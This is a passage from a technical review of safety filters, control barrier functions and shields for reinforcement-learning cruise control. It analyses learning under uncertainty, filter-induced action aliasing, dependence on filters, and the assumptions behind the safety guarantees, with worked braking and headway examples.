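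The theorem is also weaker than it looks. Cheng and colleagues state that the car stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, and use a band of two standard deviations for 95%. That width is right for a single state, but staying in the set requires the band to be correct in every state the car visits. They acknowledge a different limitation, that the designer must supply a valid safe set.

### Learning after the filter has failed

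A filter with no permitted action usually hands over to a backup controller, but a designer who doesn't know how the car responds may not have one. Capone and colleagues use such moments to collect data. They borrow the idea from bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For every action, the program calculates a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of how fast the barrier function will change, and then proceeds as follows:

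1. If some action satisfies the barrier condition even under the pessimistic estimate, the car takes the one nearest to the nominal action.
2. If none does, the car takes the action with the best optimistic estimate.
3. It holds that action for a short time Δt, measures the result and updates the model.
4. The program checks again whether the filter has a solution.

The action was safe if the optimistic estimate was right; if not, the measurement corrects the estimate, leaving one fewer error in it. Capone and colleagues prove that a limited number of measurements, N, is enough to make the filter solvable throughout the safe set.

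The car has to complete these measurements before it leaves the safe set. Suppose the filter fails when the spare gap is 1 m, and the gap can shrink at up to 20 m/s. The program may then have only 50 ms, which is enough for 5,000 measurements at one every 10 microseconds, but none at one every 0.1 s. In general, the interval Δt between measurements has to be shorter than roughly ε/(2LN), where N is the number of measurements needed, ε is a safety margin in the barrier condition, and L limits how fast the car can approach the edge of the safe set. (The published theorem reverses this inequality, but its proof needs short intervals.) N grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the margin makes the required interval at least eight times shorter.

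The cruise-control test used a headway limit of 1.8 s and a target speed of 24 m/s. The program started with an estimate of zero for the whole model, so it had no information even on whether a forward force speeds the car up. If forward and backward forces are equally large, the first exploratory action is as likely to be full acceleration as full braking. Either does little harm over the main test's interval of 10 microseconds, because an acceleration of 3 m/s² changes the speed by 0.03 mm/s in that time. The car never broke the headway limit in the 100 s simulation, and the filter no longer needed exploration after about 6 s.

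In further tests from 100 starting states, the method sometimes failed when it measured less often, though it failed less than a version that explored with random actions. An interval of 10 microseconds is 10,000 times shorter than the 0.1 s steps of several cruise controllers described earlier, and the program would also have to update its Gaussian process within that time. The result therefore shows that the idea works in principle but is far from usable in a car.

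Even "without a prior model", the program relies on prior knowledge. It used ten earlier measurements to set its kernels, and the proof depends on several further assumptions.

| Assumption | What it means for the car |
|---|---|
| In every state, some action satisfies the barrier condition with margin ε | the brakes are always strong enough |
| The speed of change has a known limit | the designer knows the highest possible closing speed and acceleration |
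| The kernel and B are right | the car's response to the pedals doesn't vary too sharply |
| The noise is independent and rarely large | a sensor with a constant bias is excluded |
| The car starts well inside the safe set | it has spare headway when learning begins |
| The unknown functions depend only on the state | the road surface doesn't change, and in the test the lead vehicle holds its speed |

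The two roads differ in how much braking they allow, which is what the theorem's assumption is about. In the earlier example with a closing speed of 12 m/s, the barrier condition required braking at 6.7 m/s². Neither road allows braking that hard, so the theorem would not apply to such a state on either. The designer has to know beforehand that the brakes are good enough, although the method can learn how to use them.

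*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) instead requires an initial set of policies known to be safe, and considers safety without any prior knowledge unrealistic. The method runs whichever safe policy is expected to reveal most about the system. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, the method adds similar policies whose cost stays within the limit even under the worst plausible model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs meets the limit, but the limit applies to expected cost, so an individual drive can still exceed it. In tests on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, the method incurred no cost while exploring, whereas a version that relied on the average model did. For tasks with camera images, the paper replaces the Gaussian process with neural networks and allows 200,000 steps of initial data collection without enforcing safety, which would be about 28 hours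 of driving at two steps a second.

### Shields with unknown parameters

A bound on a function's irregularity, such as B, is hard to check on a real car. Feng and colleagues criticise Gaussian-process methods for this reason and instead ask an expert to specify the form of the unknown function. They then use differential dynamic logic to prove the shield safe for all parameter values within certain bounds, which the program tightens while the vehicle is moving.

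In one of their examples, the vehicle's actual acceleration a depends on the commanded acceleration u through

a = θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is B (in this formula a deceleration), the vehicle can count on at least θ_min·B − φ_max. The shield uses this figure to decide when the vehicle has to brake.

Suppose the true values are θ = 0.9 and φ = 0, the strongest braking command is 6 m/s² and the acceleration sensor's noise is 0.1 m/s². The program takes one reading while coasting and another at a gentle braking command of 2 m/s², then estimates θ by dividing the difference between the readings by 2. If the readings happen to be exact and each bound is allowed a one in a million chance of error, θ is at least 0.56 and φ is at most 0.48 m/s². These bounds guarantee 2.9 m/s² of braking, enough to stop within 69 m from 20 m/s. Averaging 100 such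 pairs of readings reduces the uncertainty tenfold and the guaranteed stopping distance to 39 m, compared with a true stopping distance of 37 m.

Each time the program tightens a bound, it uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the program stops tightening the bounds, and the vehicle remains safe with the same overall probability. The proof also requires that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

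The program must choose which readings to average without seeing their values. If it took 100 readings and kept only the most favourable one, the result would typically be wrong by 2.5 times the sensor noise, and the shield would overestimate how well the car can brake. For the same reason, the program must not reuse a reading in a later decision.

Feng and colleagues tested their shields on simulated trains, a robot and aircraft, but not on cars. The table gives average results for two of the train tasks. In the first, a train repeatedly crosses a hill. In the second, it runs on a new irregular track in every episode, with little sensor noise.

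| Shield | Hill: return | Hill: crashes in training | New tracks: return | New tracks: crashes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 111 | 10.0 | 103 |
| Fixed bounds | 5.5 | 0 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Bounds that tighten | 7.0 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 |

Both shields prevented every crash. Measuring the slope recovered about half of the performance lost to the fixed shield on the hill and almost four-fifths on the new tracks.

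Gentle braking can reveal what hard braking will do if the car's response is linear, as the formula for uncertain acceleration assumes. On the second of the two roads, the response is not linear, because the brakes follow gentle commands exactly but deliver no more than 4 m/s². From gentle braking alone, the program would estimate θ = 1 and φ = 0, and the shield would use 6 m/s² as the available braking. The proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to this car. A designer who suspects such a limit could add the maximum braking as a third unknown, start it at 4 m/s², and let the program raise it only after the car has actually braked harder.

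## What a filter does to learning

Reinforcement learning credits each reward to the action that produced it. A safety filter complicates this because the car may carry out a different acceleration from the one the learner proposed. The reward then reflects what the car did, and the designer has to decide which acceleration the program should record.

### Recording a corrected step

In the earlier run of full accelerations with a minimum headway of 1 s, the filter replaced the learner's fourth proposal, an acceleration of 3 m/s², with braking at 1.6 m/s². If the lead vehicle holds its speed, the headway half a second later is 1.04 s, and Li and colleagues' reward is −0.21. Without the filter, the headway would be 0.92 s and the reward −0.33.

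Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare four ways to record such a step.

| What the program stores | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 m/s² | −0.21 |
| Executed action | −1.6 m/s² | −0.21 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 3 m/s² | −0.92 |
| Both, as two records | −1.6 m/s² and 3 m/s² | −0.21 and −0.92 |

The penalty in the table is 0.3 times the square of (uₙ − u)/3, where uₙ is the proposed acceleration, u is the executed acceleration, and 3 m/s² is half the width of the action range. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses a penalty of this form.

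Li and colleagues' robust action governor stores the proposed action. The learner then learns that proposing full acceleration in this state leads to a reward of −0.21, which is true as long as the filter is on. Krasowski and colleagues cite a result by Gros and others that ordinary Q-learning needs no other change to work with such records. But every proposal between −1.6 and 3 m/s² produces the same braking and the same reward, so the rewards don't teach the learner to propose braking itself.

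Storing the executed action gives the learner correct data about how the car responds, but no information about the action it proposed. If it overvalues full acceleration, that estimate stays too high, and it will propose full acceleration again. The error can also spread to earlier states through the maximum in the Q-learning update, unless the program takes that maximum over safe actions only. Some algorithms also assume that all their data come from the current policy, and an action chosen by the filter breaks that assumption.

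A penalty lets the learner distinguish between its proposals. Proposing to accelerate at 3 m/s² earns −0.92, holding the speed earns −0.30 and braking at 1.6 m/s² earns −0.21, so the learner does best by braking before the filter has to. But the penalty also changes the objective, and a heavy one may make the learner keep further from the limit than safety requires.

Krasowski and colleagues tested these records on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. It also beat the average of the unfiltered learners.

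### When many proposals lead to one action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying problem action aliasing, meaning that the filter maps many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the car-following example, 77% of the action range leads to braking at 1.6 m/s². A policy network improves by following the slope of the estimated value, but the true value is flat across that part of the range. Suppose braking at 2.5 m/s² would earn the most reward in the long run. A network that currently proposes accelerating at 3 m/s² gets no signal to shift its proposals toward braking, so the car keeps braking at 1.6 m/s².

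Kushwaha and Biron saw learning stop completely for this reason in a task that required balancing a pole on a moving cart. Four of 10 training runs never learned the task, with returns of 8 to 32 compared with about 136 for the others. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action, and the estimated value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. Adding the correction penalty fixed all four stalled runs, but with a penalty about three times as large, one of them recovered only partly.

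They also trained the value network on executed actions while keeping the penalty, but one run in ten still stalled. The policy network's updates relied on value estimates for proposals on which the value network had never trained. Training took about six times as long, because the program had to solve the filter's optimisation problem for every update target.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

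A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, which then receives the learner's proposed action. Any standard algorithm works with this setup without modification. Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last layer of the policy network. The program then calculates how the safe action changes when the proposed action changes, and uses this to train the network through the filter. This requires more computation and a differentiable filter.

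Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same under both designs. The individual updates are also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate the value of states instead of actions. The designs differ for policies that output a single action.

When the filter is part of the environment, aliasing makes the value estimate flat. When it is part of the policy, the estimate covers only safe actions and keeps its slope, but the filter's own slope is zero. For example, the car brakes at 1.6 m/s² whether the network proposes an acceleration of 2 or 3 m/s². The network therefore gets no gradient in either case. If the car also steers, the gradient disappears only in the direction in which the filter pushes the action back, so the network can still improve along the edge of the safe set.

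In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was in the policy. The filter's slope is exactly zero, whereas an imperfect value network may still have some slope where the true value has none. Remedies narrow the difference. Penalizing corrections works when the filter is in the environment. A filter in the policy needs an extra term in the network's training objective, because a penalty in the reward can't restore a slope that the filter has removed. With this term, the policy version matched or outperformed the improved environment version on a range of tasks.

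For cruise control, these results favour putting the filter in the environment and penalising its corrections. Acceleration is the only action, so a filter in the policy would remove the whole training signal whenever it corrected the acceleration.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

Choosing the nearest safe action, which researchers call projection, is one way to correct a proposal. In the example, the safe accelerations run from −3 to −1.6 m/s², and projection picks −1.6. Replacement ignores the proposal and uses either a random safe action or a fixed fail-safe one, such as braking at 3 m/s². Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions, which on a grid spaced at 1 m/s² are −3 and −2. With a continuous action, the program can map the policy's full output range onto the safe interval, so that different outputs always produce different accelerations and no aliasing occurs.

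Krasowski and colleagues' 2022 benchmark compared all three on the quadrotor and on an inverted pendulum. The filtered learners never broke the safety limits, while the unfiltered ones still did after training had converged. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than the other two methods. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller already exists, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left the projection without a solution.

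Projection also tends to leave the ego vehicle with few safe actions at the next step. If the lead vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle brakes at 1.6 m/s², the ego vehicle ends the step on the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is still safe. With a random replacement action, it would usually have braked harder and had more safe actions to choose from.

Newer work weakens the case against projection. The benchmark's ranking comes from runs that stored the proposed action without a penalty, where aliasing does the most damage. Kushwaha and Biron used projection with a penalty on six balancing and flying tasks, which included quadrotors moving in three dimensions. With soft actor-critic as the learning algorithm, no test episode under normal conditions broke a limit that the filter protected, and returns were close to those of unfiltered learners.

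Random braking between 1.6 and 3 m/s² would also be uncomfortable for passengers, and a fail-safe action would brake fully at every correction. Masking suits cruise control because the safe accelerations form an interval. It is harder to apply to steering and acceleration together, because no efficient general method exists for safe sets that are far from box-shaped.

### Does filtering cost performance?

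A common objection to filters is that a learner which may not explore freely will end up with a worse policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The filter is perfect in Hsu and colleagues' sense, so it blocks only actions that could leave the largest safe set.
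- Every training episode starts in that set.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter remains in place after training.

The proof builds on Hsu and colleagues' argument that the best policy under such a filter is as good as the best safe one, and extends it to nearly optimal policies. If a learned policy's return is within ε of the best filtered return, it is also within ε of the best safe return. An algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems will also converge on the filtered one, because an ordinary problem with a fixed filter added is still an ordinary problem.

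The theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find this policy, or how long it will take, so Kushwaha and Biron's stalled runs don't contradict it. The theorem also compares against the best safe policy, and a safety limit can itself greatly reduce the return. On one of Kushwaha and Biron's tasks, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, an unrestricted learner had a return of 10,194 but broke the limit in 98% of steps. The filtered learner's return was 2,710, and a learner trained with penalties instead of a filter reached 2,751, so almost all of the loss came from the speed limit rather than the filter.

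Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small simulated car that had to either reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. They could not calculate a perfect filter for a system with more than 40 observed values, so they trained neural networks to approximate one. One version worked like model predictive shielding, with a learned backup policy that had to bring the car to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each task. Another version, which needed less computation, relied on a network's estimate of safety. It had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered learner or constrained policy optimisation.

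Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the returns of the unfiltered one. In the circling task, the stopping-based filter also sped up learning and led to a clearly higher final return, probably because the unfiltered car kept hitting the wall. Unfiltered episodes ended at the first violation, so the learner lost all later reward in an episode when it crashed. Learning with a filter can therefore work better than learning from crashes, but the comparison would be less favourable to the filter if crashes were rare.

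A filter that is stricter than necessary can reduce performance. The truck filter, with its slow closing speeds, is an example, although it increased fuel use very little in steady traffic. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a filter based on a backup controller, so their learned policy is optimal only among the policies that the backup controller can certify as safe. They therefore train the backup controller first, so that it can recover from as many states as possible.

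A filter's effect can also depend on whether other cars react. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, used recorded traffic from the highD dataset to train motorway drivers that control both steering and acceleration. On recorded traffic held back for testing, the filtered driver reached its goal in 93% of trips and the unfiltered one in 83%. In a simulator where the other cars reacted, the filtered driver succeeded in 69% of trips and the unfiltered one in 88%. A filtered driver trained with a correction penalty reached 82%, so most of the loss was avoidable, but a designer can't assume that a practical filter won't reduce performance.

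### Does the learner come to depend on the filter?

There is a stronger case that a learner can come to depend on the filter. If it stores the actions it proposed and receives no penalty when the filter changes them, it can keep proposing full acceleration behind a slower car, because the filter always turns that into braking. The car would then accelerate toward the one ahead if someone switched the filter off.

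Wang measured this by removing the filter after training. On the recorded traffic, the driver trained without a filter crashed into other vehicles in 3.07% of trips. The driver trained with a filter crashed in 29.27% and left the road in another 18.85%. When the correction penalty was added to training with the filter, the driver crashed in 4.33% of trips and left the road in 0.34%. The penalty removed most of the dependence on the filter, but the resulting driver was no safer than the one that had learned without a filter, by crashing in simulation.

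*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The safety reward penalised proposed actions that broke the barrier condition or were far from the filtered action. The table gives the success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
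|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the filter was removed, the robot trained only with a filter did worse than one that had never had a filter. Training with both the filter and the safety reward made the robot cautious, but so did the safety reward alone. The combination scored 92.7% and the safety reward alone 91.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the robot's movements were noisy, the combination had a clearer advantage, with 91.7% compared with 87.6%. In this study, the filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training.

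The same study also trained a controller for a humanoid robot in simulation, then ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when following its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high on which a robot trained without the safety terms stumbled. Yang and colleagues left out the filter because noisy estimates of the robot's position make filters unreliable and onboard computing power is limited. These demonstrations don't establish how often the robot would fail.

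A barrier function can also teach caution if no filter ever runs. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, trained small simulated vehicles that share their positions and speeds to cross a four-way junction. At every step, the program inserts the vehicles' actions into the barrier condition. If the result ψ is negative, the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, up to a maximum of 1:

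penalty = min(−ψ/ψ₀, 1)

where ψ₀ is a threshold chosen by the designer.

The simple barrier rule for headway shows why this helps. With a minimum headway of 1 s and γ at 1 per second, the car in the fourth step of the example has 2.1 m of spare gap and a closing speed of 4.5 m/s. If the learner proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², ψ is 2.1 − 4.5 − 3 = −5.4, and the learner is penalized for the proposal. If it proposes braking at 2.4 m/s², ψ is zero, so there is no penalty. The time to collision is 5.9 s for both proposals, so a penalty based on it would be the same for both at that moment.

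Xu and Alrifaee scored each policy by adding 1 for every completed crossing, subtracting 1 for every collision, and deducting a little for uncomfortable driving. Across all the settings they tried, policies trained with the barrier-based reward averaged 7.2, while those trained with rewards based on time to collision and on distance averaged −2.3 and −2.8. With the best settings, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, so the barrier-based reward's main advantage over the time-to-collision reward was that it was easier to tune.

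They also calculated how much a filter would have had to correct each of these best policies. The figure was 1.3% for the barrier-based reward, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. The size of the correction does not measure the crash rate, and neither does the score, because nine crossings without a collision count the same as twelve crossings with three collisions.

### Whether to remove the filter after training

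The evidence so far does not support removing the filter from a car. Even with penalties or safety rewards, policies without it failed in about 4% of Wang's motorway trips and 7% of the navigation tests. At a 4% crash rate, a commuter making two trips a day would crash about once a fortnight. Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotors came closest to flying safely without a filter, with at most 2.1% of episodes unsafe on average for any task and 4.0% for the worst policy.

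A filter that rarely intervenes is weak evidence that the policy is safe without it. While the filter is on, it keeps the car out of states in which the policy has had no practice. Without the filter, a single bad acceleration can take the car into one of those states, where the policy hasn't learned what to do. The designer therefore has to test the policy with the filter off.

Kushwaha and Biron offer a suitable test. They fix the policy, run it for a set number of new episodes and count the unsafe ones. If at most 8 of 300 episodes are unsafe, they can certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all episodes would be unsafe. The certificate requires no model of the system, but it applies only to that exact controller in the conditions tested. Of 120 policies trained without a filter, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed with a filter added after training.

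A limit of 5% is far too loose for driving. To show with the same confidence that a car crashes on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, the designer would need about 30,000 crash-free trips with the filter off. A simulator could run that many, but the result would hold only for the simulated traffic.

Removing the filter would also bring little benefit in cruise control. Li and colleagues' filter is already fast enough for car-following, and the guarantee of the best safe performance in Oh and colleagues' theorem holds only while the filter is in place. The correction penalty is still useful because a learner trained with it is more likely to brake on its own if the filter briefly fails.

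## What the guarantees assume

Safety filters and shields guarantee that the car never breaks the safety limit, provided that it starts in the safe set, the model describes how both vehicles move, disturbances stay within the stated bounds, and the filter finds a permitted action at every step. If any of these conditions fails, the car may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies.

For the robust action governor of Li and colleagues, the last condition follows from the others if the safe set is exact. Designers of other filters have to establish that condition separately. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) states four assumptions: the vehicles move as the model predicts, a collision is still avoidable at the start, it remains avoidable when another vehicle appears later, and all vehicles exchange data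 by radio without delay.

### When the lead vehicle brakes too hard

Li and colleagues assume that the lead vehicle brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s². This fits ordinary city driving, but drivers brake much harder in an emergency. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) allows for lead braking of up to 10 m/s².

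Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead vehicle brakes to a halt at 8 m/s². It stops within 30² ÷ (2 × 8) = 56 m. The ego vehicle, braking at its limit of 3 m/s², needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3) = 150 m. To avoid a crash, it has to start 94 m behind, a headway of 3.1 s. The longest headway that Li and colleagues permit is 2 s, or 60 m. From there, the ego vehicle has 116 m of road before it reaches the stopped car, and hits it at

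√(30² − 2 × 3 × 116) ≈ 14 m/s

This assumes that the ego vehicle brakes fully from the first instant, which the governor would not require. If the learner instead holds its speed, after 1 s the gap is 56 m and the closing speed is 8 m/s. The governor still classifies this state as safe because its model has the lead vehicle braking gently from then on. Half a second later, the gap is 51 m and the closing speed is 12 m/s. Keeping a 1 s headway from that state would require a 57 m gap even under the governor's bounds, so the governor has no safe action left. If the ego vehicle brakes fully from that moment, it hits the lead vehicle at 22 m/s.

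One response is to widen only the bound on the lead vehicle's braking, to 8 m/s². The ego vehicle then needs a 94 m gap at 30 m/s, which is outside the permitted band, so the safe set would contain no steady following at that speed. A 2 s headway is enough only up to 19 m/s. Longer gaps also reduce traffic flow. If every car is 5 m long and drives at 30 m/s, a lane carries 2,160 cars an hour at a 1.5 s headway but only about 1,090 with 94 m gaps.

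Another reply is to let the ego vehicle brake harder. The table shows the gap the ego vehicle needs behind a lead vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², if both vehicles start at 30 m/s.

| Ego braking | Delay before braking | Gap needed | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | none | 94 m | 3.1 s |
| 5 m/s² | none | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 15 m | 0.5 s |

Harder braking therefore brings the required gap back within normal following distances, even with a delay.

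A designer can also keep the comfortable limit for normal driving and add a separate emergency system that brakes at 6 m/s². At a 2 s headway, this system can start braking up to 1.4 s after the lead vehicle does, but at a 1 s headway it must start in less than 0.4 s, which is shorter than one of the governor's steps. This option requires little extra following distance, but safety in an emergency depends on a system that the governor's proof does not cover.

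### What the cruise-control standard allows

ISO 15622 caps the controller's braking at 3.5 m/s² at high speed, so braking at 6 or 8 m/s² has to come from the driver or a separate system. If the controller brakes at the cap, the gap needed in the example is 72 m.

Li and colleagues' model leaves out the time braking takes to build up, which adds to this distance. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) uses a standard under which a cruise controller may increase its braking by no more than 2.5 m/s² per second, on average, at speeds above 20 m/s. At that limit, reaching 3.5 m/s² takes 1.4 s, which has about the same effect as a 0.7 s delay. The required gap rises to 93 m, almost as large as the gap needed with immediate braking at 3 m/s².

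In other respects, their bounds are close to the standard's. Their headway band of 1 to 2 s is within the standard's range, and their braking limit is below its cap. But their acceleration limit of 3 m/s² is too high for motorway speeds, because the standard's cap on acceleration falls from 4 to 2 m/s² as speed rises, according to *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems*. Other studies assume much stronger brakes. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and Molnar (2023) let every simulated vehicle brake at up to 7 m/s², so their results would not carry over to a cruise controller that keeps to the ISO limits.

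The standard does not cover emergencies either. ISO intends basic systems for free-flowing traffic, which it defines as excluding emergency braking. Full-speed-range systems, which also work in congested traffic, only attempt to stop behind a vehicle they are already tracking, within their "limited deceleration capabilities". The draft of the next edition, on which ISO members are voting, describes the scope in the same way. A proof that assumes the lead car brakes gently therefore suits cruise control as ISO defines it, with a driver ready to take over, but it would be poor evidence for letting the car drive unsupervised.

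### The starting state and the sensors

A driver can switch on cruise control at any moment, including 20 m behind another car at 30 m/s. The headway is then 0.67 s, which is outside the safe set if the minimum is 1 s. The designer has to block activation in such states or provide a separate controller that opens the gap first. The same problem arises when the driver presses the accelerator and then returns control to the system.

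The guarantees also depend on how accurately the car measures its state. Suppose the filter enforces a 1 s headway, and the measured gap can be 1 m too long and the measured ego speed 0.5 m/s too low. The true spare gap can then be 1.5 m smaller than the measured one, so the filter has to keep 1.5 m in reserve. An error in closing speed can matter more. At a true closing speed of 10.5 m/s, a governor that measures 10 m/s underestimates the gap it needs by 2.4 m.

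Yu and colleagues derive a general margin for cars that must estimate part of the state. They multiply the largest possible estimation error by the most the barrier function can change per unit of error. In their method, the error shrinks over time. If it shrinks at least as fast as the filter lets the spare gap shrink, the barrier condition needs no extra term, but the car must start far enough inside the safe set to cover the initial error. Radar noise does not shrink over time, so a filter that relies on radar needs a permanent margin. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* adds that weather affects radar and that its precision probably falls with distance.

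No margin of this kind covers a vehicle that the sensors miss altogether. If they miss a stationary queue, the filter will allow full acceleration towards it. ISO's exemption for slow-moving objects covers anything below 1 m/s or a tenth of the ego vehicle's speed, whichever is higher, so at 30 m/s it includes a car moving at 2.9 m/s.

The lead vehicle can also reveal a stopped car when it changes lanes. If the stopped car is 80 m away and the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² leads to a crash at 20 m/s, while immediate braking at 8 m/s² stops the ego vehicle with 24 m to spare. Like a cut-in, this event is outside the car-following model, even if the sensors detect the stopped car immediately.

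### Delays, control steps and the lead vehicle's acceleration

*Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* puts the total delay of a cruise controller at 0.5 to 1 s, including sensing, computing and mechanical response. Li and colleagues' model has no delay. Under their bounds on acceleration and a 1 s headway limit, a car at 30 m/s approaching one at 20 m/s needs a gap of 46 m without a delay. If its brakes respond half a second late and it holds its speed in the meantime, it needs 55 m. If it was accelerating at 3 m/s² when the filter intervened and keeps accelerating at that rate during the delay, it needs 66 m. If the designer knows the delay, the filter can be built to predict the state when the command will take effect. If the delay varies, the filter has to allow for the longest one.

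The time between control steps causes only small errors as long as the lead vehicle stays within its bounds, because the filter already allows for what it might do. But if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², it can lose 4 m/s before a controller with half-second steps measures its speed again, compared with at most 0.8 m/s for steps of 0.1 s. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantees apply only at the instants when the controller acts.

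Some filters also need the lead vehicle's acceleration. Radar does not measure it directly, and calculating it from successive speed readings magnifies their errors. Alan and colleagues' truck instead receives it by radio from the lead vehicle. Their required gap depends on both vehicles' speeds, so the filter's condition contains the rate at which the lead vehicle is slowing. At 16 m/s, their parameters give

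highest permitted acceleration = (0.1·h + 0.84·w) ÷ 1.58

where h is the spare gap and w the lead vehicle's acceleration. If the lead vehicle brakes at 10 m/s² and the message fails to arrive, a filter that assumes w = 0 permits a command that is 5.3 m/s² too high. Assuming the worst case at all times would be extremely cautious, because the truck would need 84 m of spare gap just to hold its speed. Li and colleagues' governor needs no such measurement, but it can afford to assume the worst case partly because its bounds are narrow.

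### Input-to-state safety

Input-to-state safety guarantees a limit on how far a car can leave the safe set, rather than guaranteeing that the car never leaves. The limit depends on the size of the disturbance. Alan and colleagues apply the idea to vehicles whose acceleration does not exactly match the controller's command.

The simple barrier rule for headway, with a spare gap of h = d − τ·v, shows how it works. Suppose the delivered acceleration can differ from the command u by up to δ. The robust filter adds a term to the usual barrier condition:

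Δv − τ·u ≥ −γ·h + τ²/ε

The designer chooses ε. The extra term lowers the highest permitted acceleration by τ/ε, so a smaller ε makes the filter more cautious. In the worst case, the acceleration error makes the spare gap shrink faster by τδ. However, τ²/ε − τδ is never less than −εδ²/4. A car that starts in the safe set therefore always satisfies

h ≥ −εδ²/(4γ)

With τ = 1 s, γ = 1 per second, δ = 1 m/s² and ε = 2, the filter lowers the permitted acceleration by 0.5 m/s², and the gap is never more than 0.5 m too short. Under the ordinary condition, it could be 1 m too short.

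Alan and colleagues tested the method on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. The controller followed a hand-designed rule and did not learn. In each run, a person steered the truck, which travelled at 16 m/s, and the controller received a recording of a lead vehicle braking hard. A second vehicle reproduced the lead vehicle's movement for visualisation.

In simulation, the ordinary barrier filter kept the required gap. On the real truck, it repeatedly failed to because the acceleration lagged behind the command. The two differed by up to about 4 m/s², so Alan and colleagues set δ to 4.5 m/s² and redesigned the filter. They also let ε shrink at a rate λ as the truck approached the edge of the safe set, so that the filter was most cautious there. They tried nine settings, with three runs each. The table gives five of those settings.

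| ε at the edge | λ | Guaranteed spare gap | Lowest measured spare gap | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

The truck kept the required gap in five of the nine settings. The first setting in the table doubled the normal following distance of 25 m. The fourth kept the gap with 4.7 m of extra distance, which is a small increase for correcting a large actuator error.

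The measured results are much better evidence of safety than the guarantees. The strongest of the nine guarantees is that the gap will be at most 3.8 m too short. The truck's required gap at standstill is 2 m, so this does not rule out a collision, and the truck broke its limit in that setting. The guarantees are weak because they allow for an error of 4.5 m/s² that lasts indefinitely, while a delay causes a large error only when the command changes. The value of δ came from measurements on one truck, and worn brakes or a wet road could produce a larger error. Because the controller received recorded data, the runs did not test what happens when radio messages are lost.

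### When the filter has no solution

Xu and colleagues explain how a barrier filter can require impossible braking behind a stopped car. A one-step condition lets the spare gap shrink by up to a fixed fraction per step, regardless of speed. If the fraction is 10% and the step is 0.1 s, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 2 m per step, so the filter first requires braking when the spare gap falls below 20 m. The car needs 67 m to stop at 3 m/s² and 25 m even at 8 m/s². The filter can therefore satisfy its condition at every step until a crash is already unavoidable.

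The brakes can also weaken while the car is using them. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) simulates a cruise controller that must stay at least 10 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at a constant 13.9 m/s. When slipping tyres gradually reduced the available braking from 3.6 to 2.0 m/s², an ordinary barrier filter reached a point where no control input satisfied its constraints. The paper's adaptive filter still had a valid input because it can change how strict the barrier condition is while the car drives.

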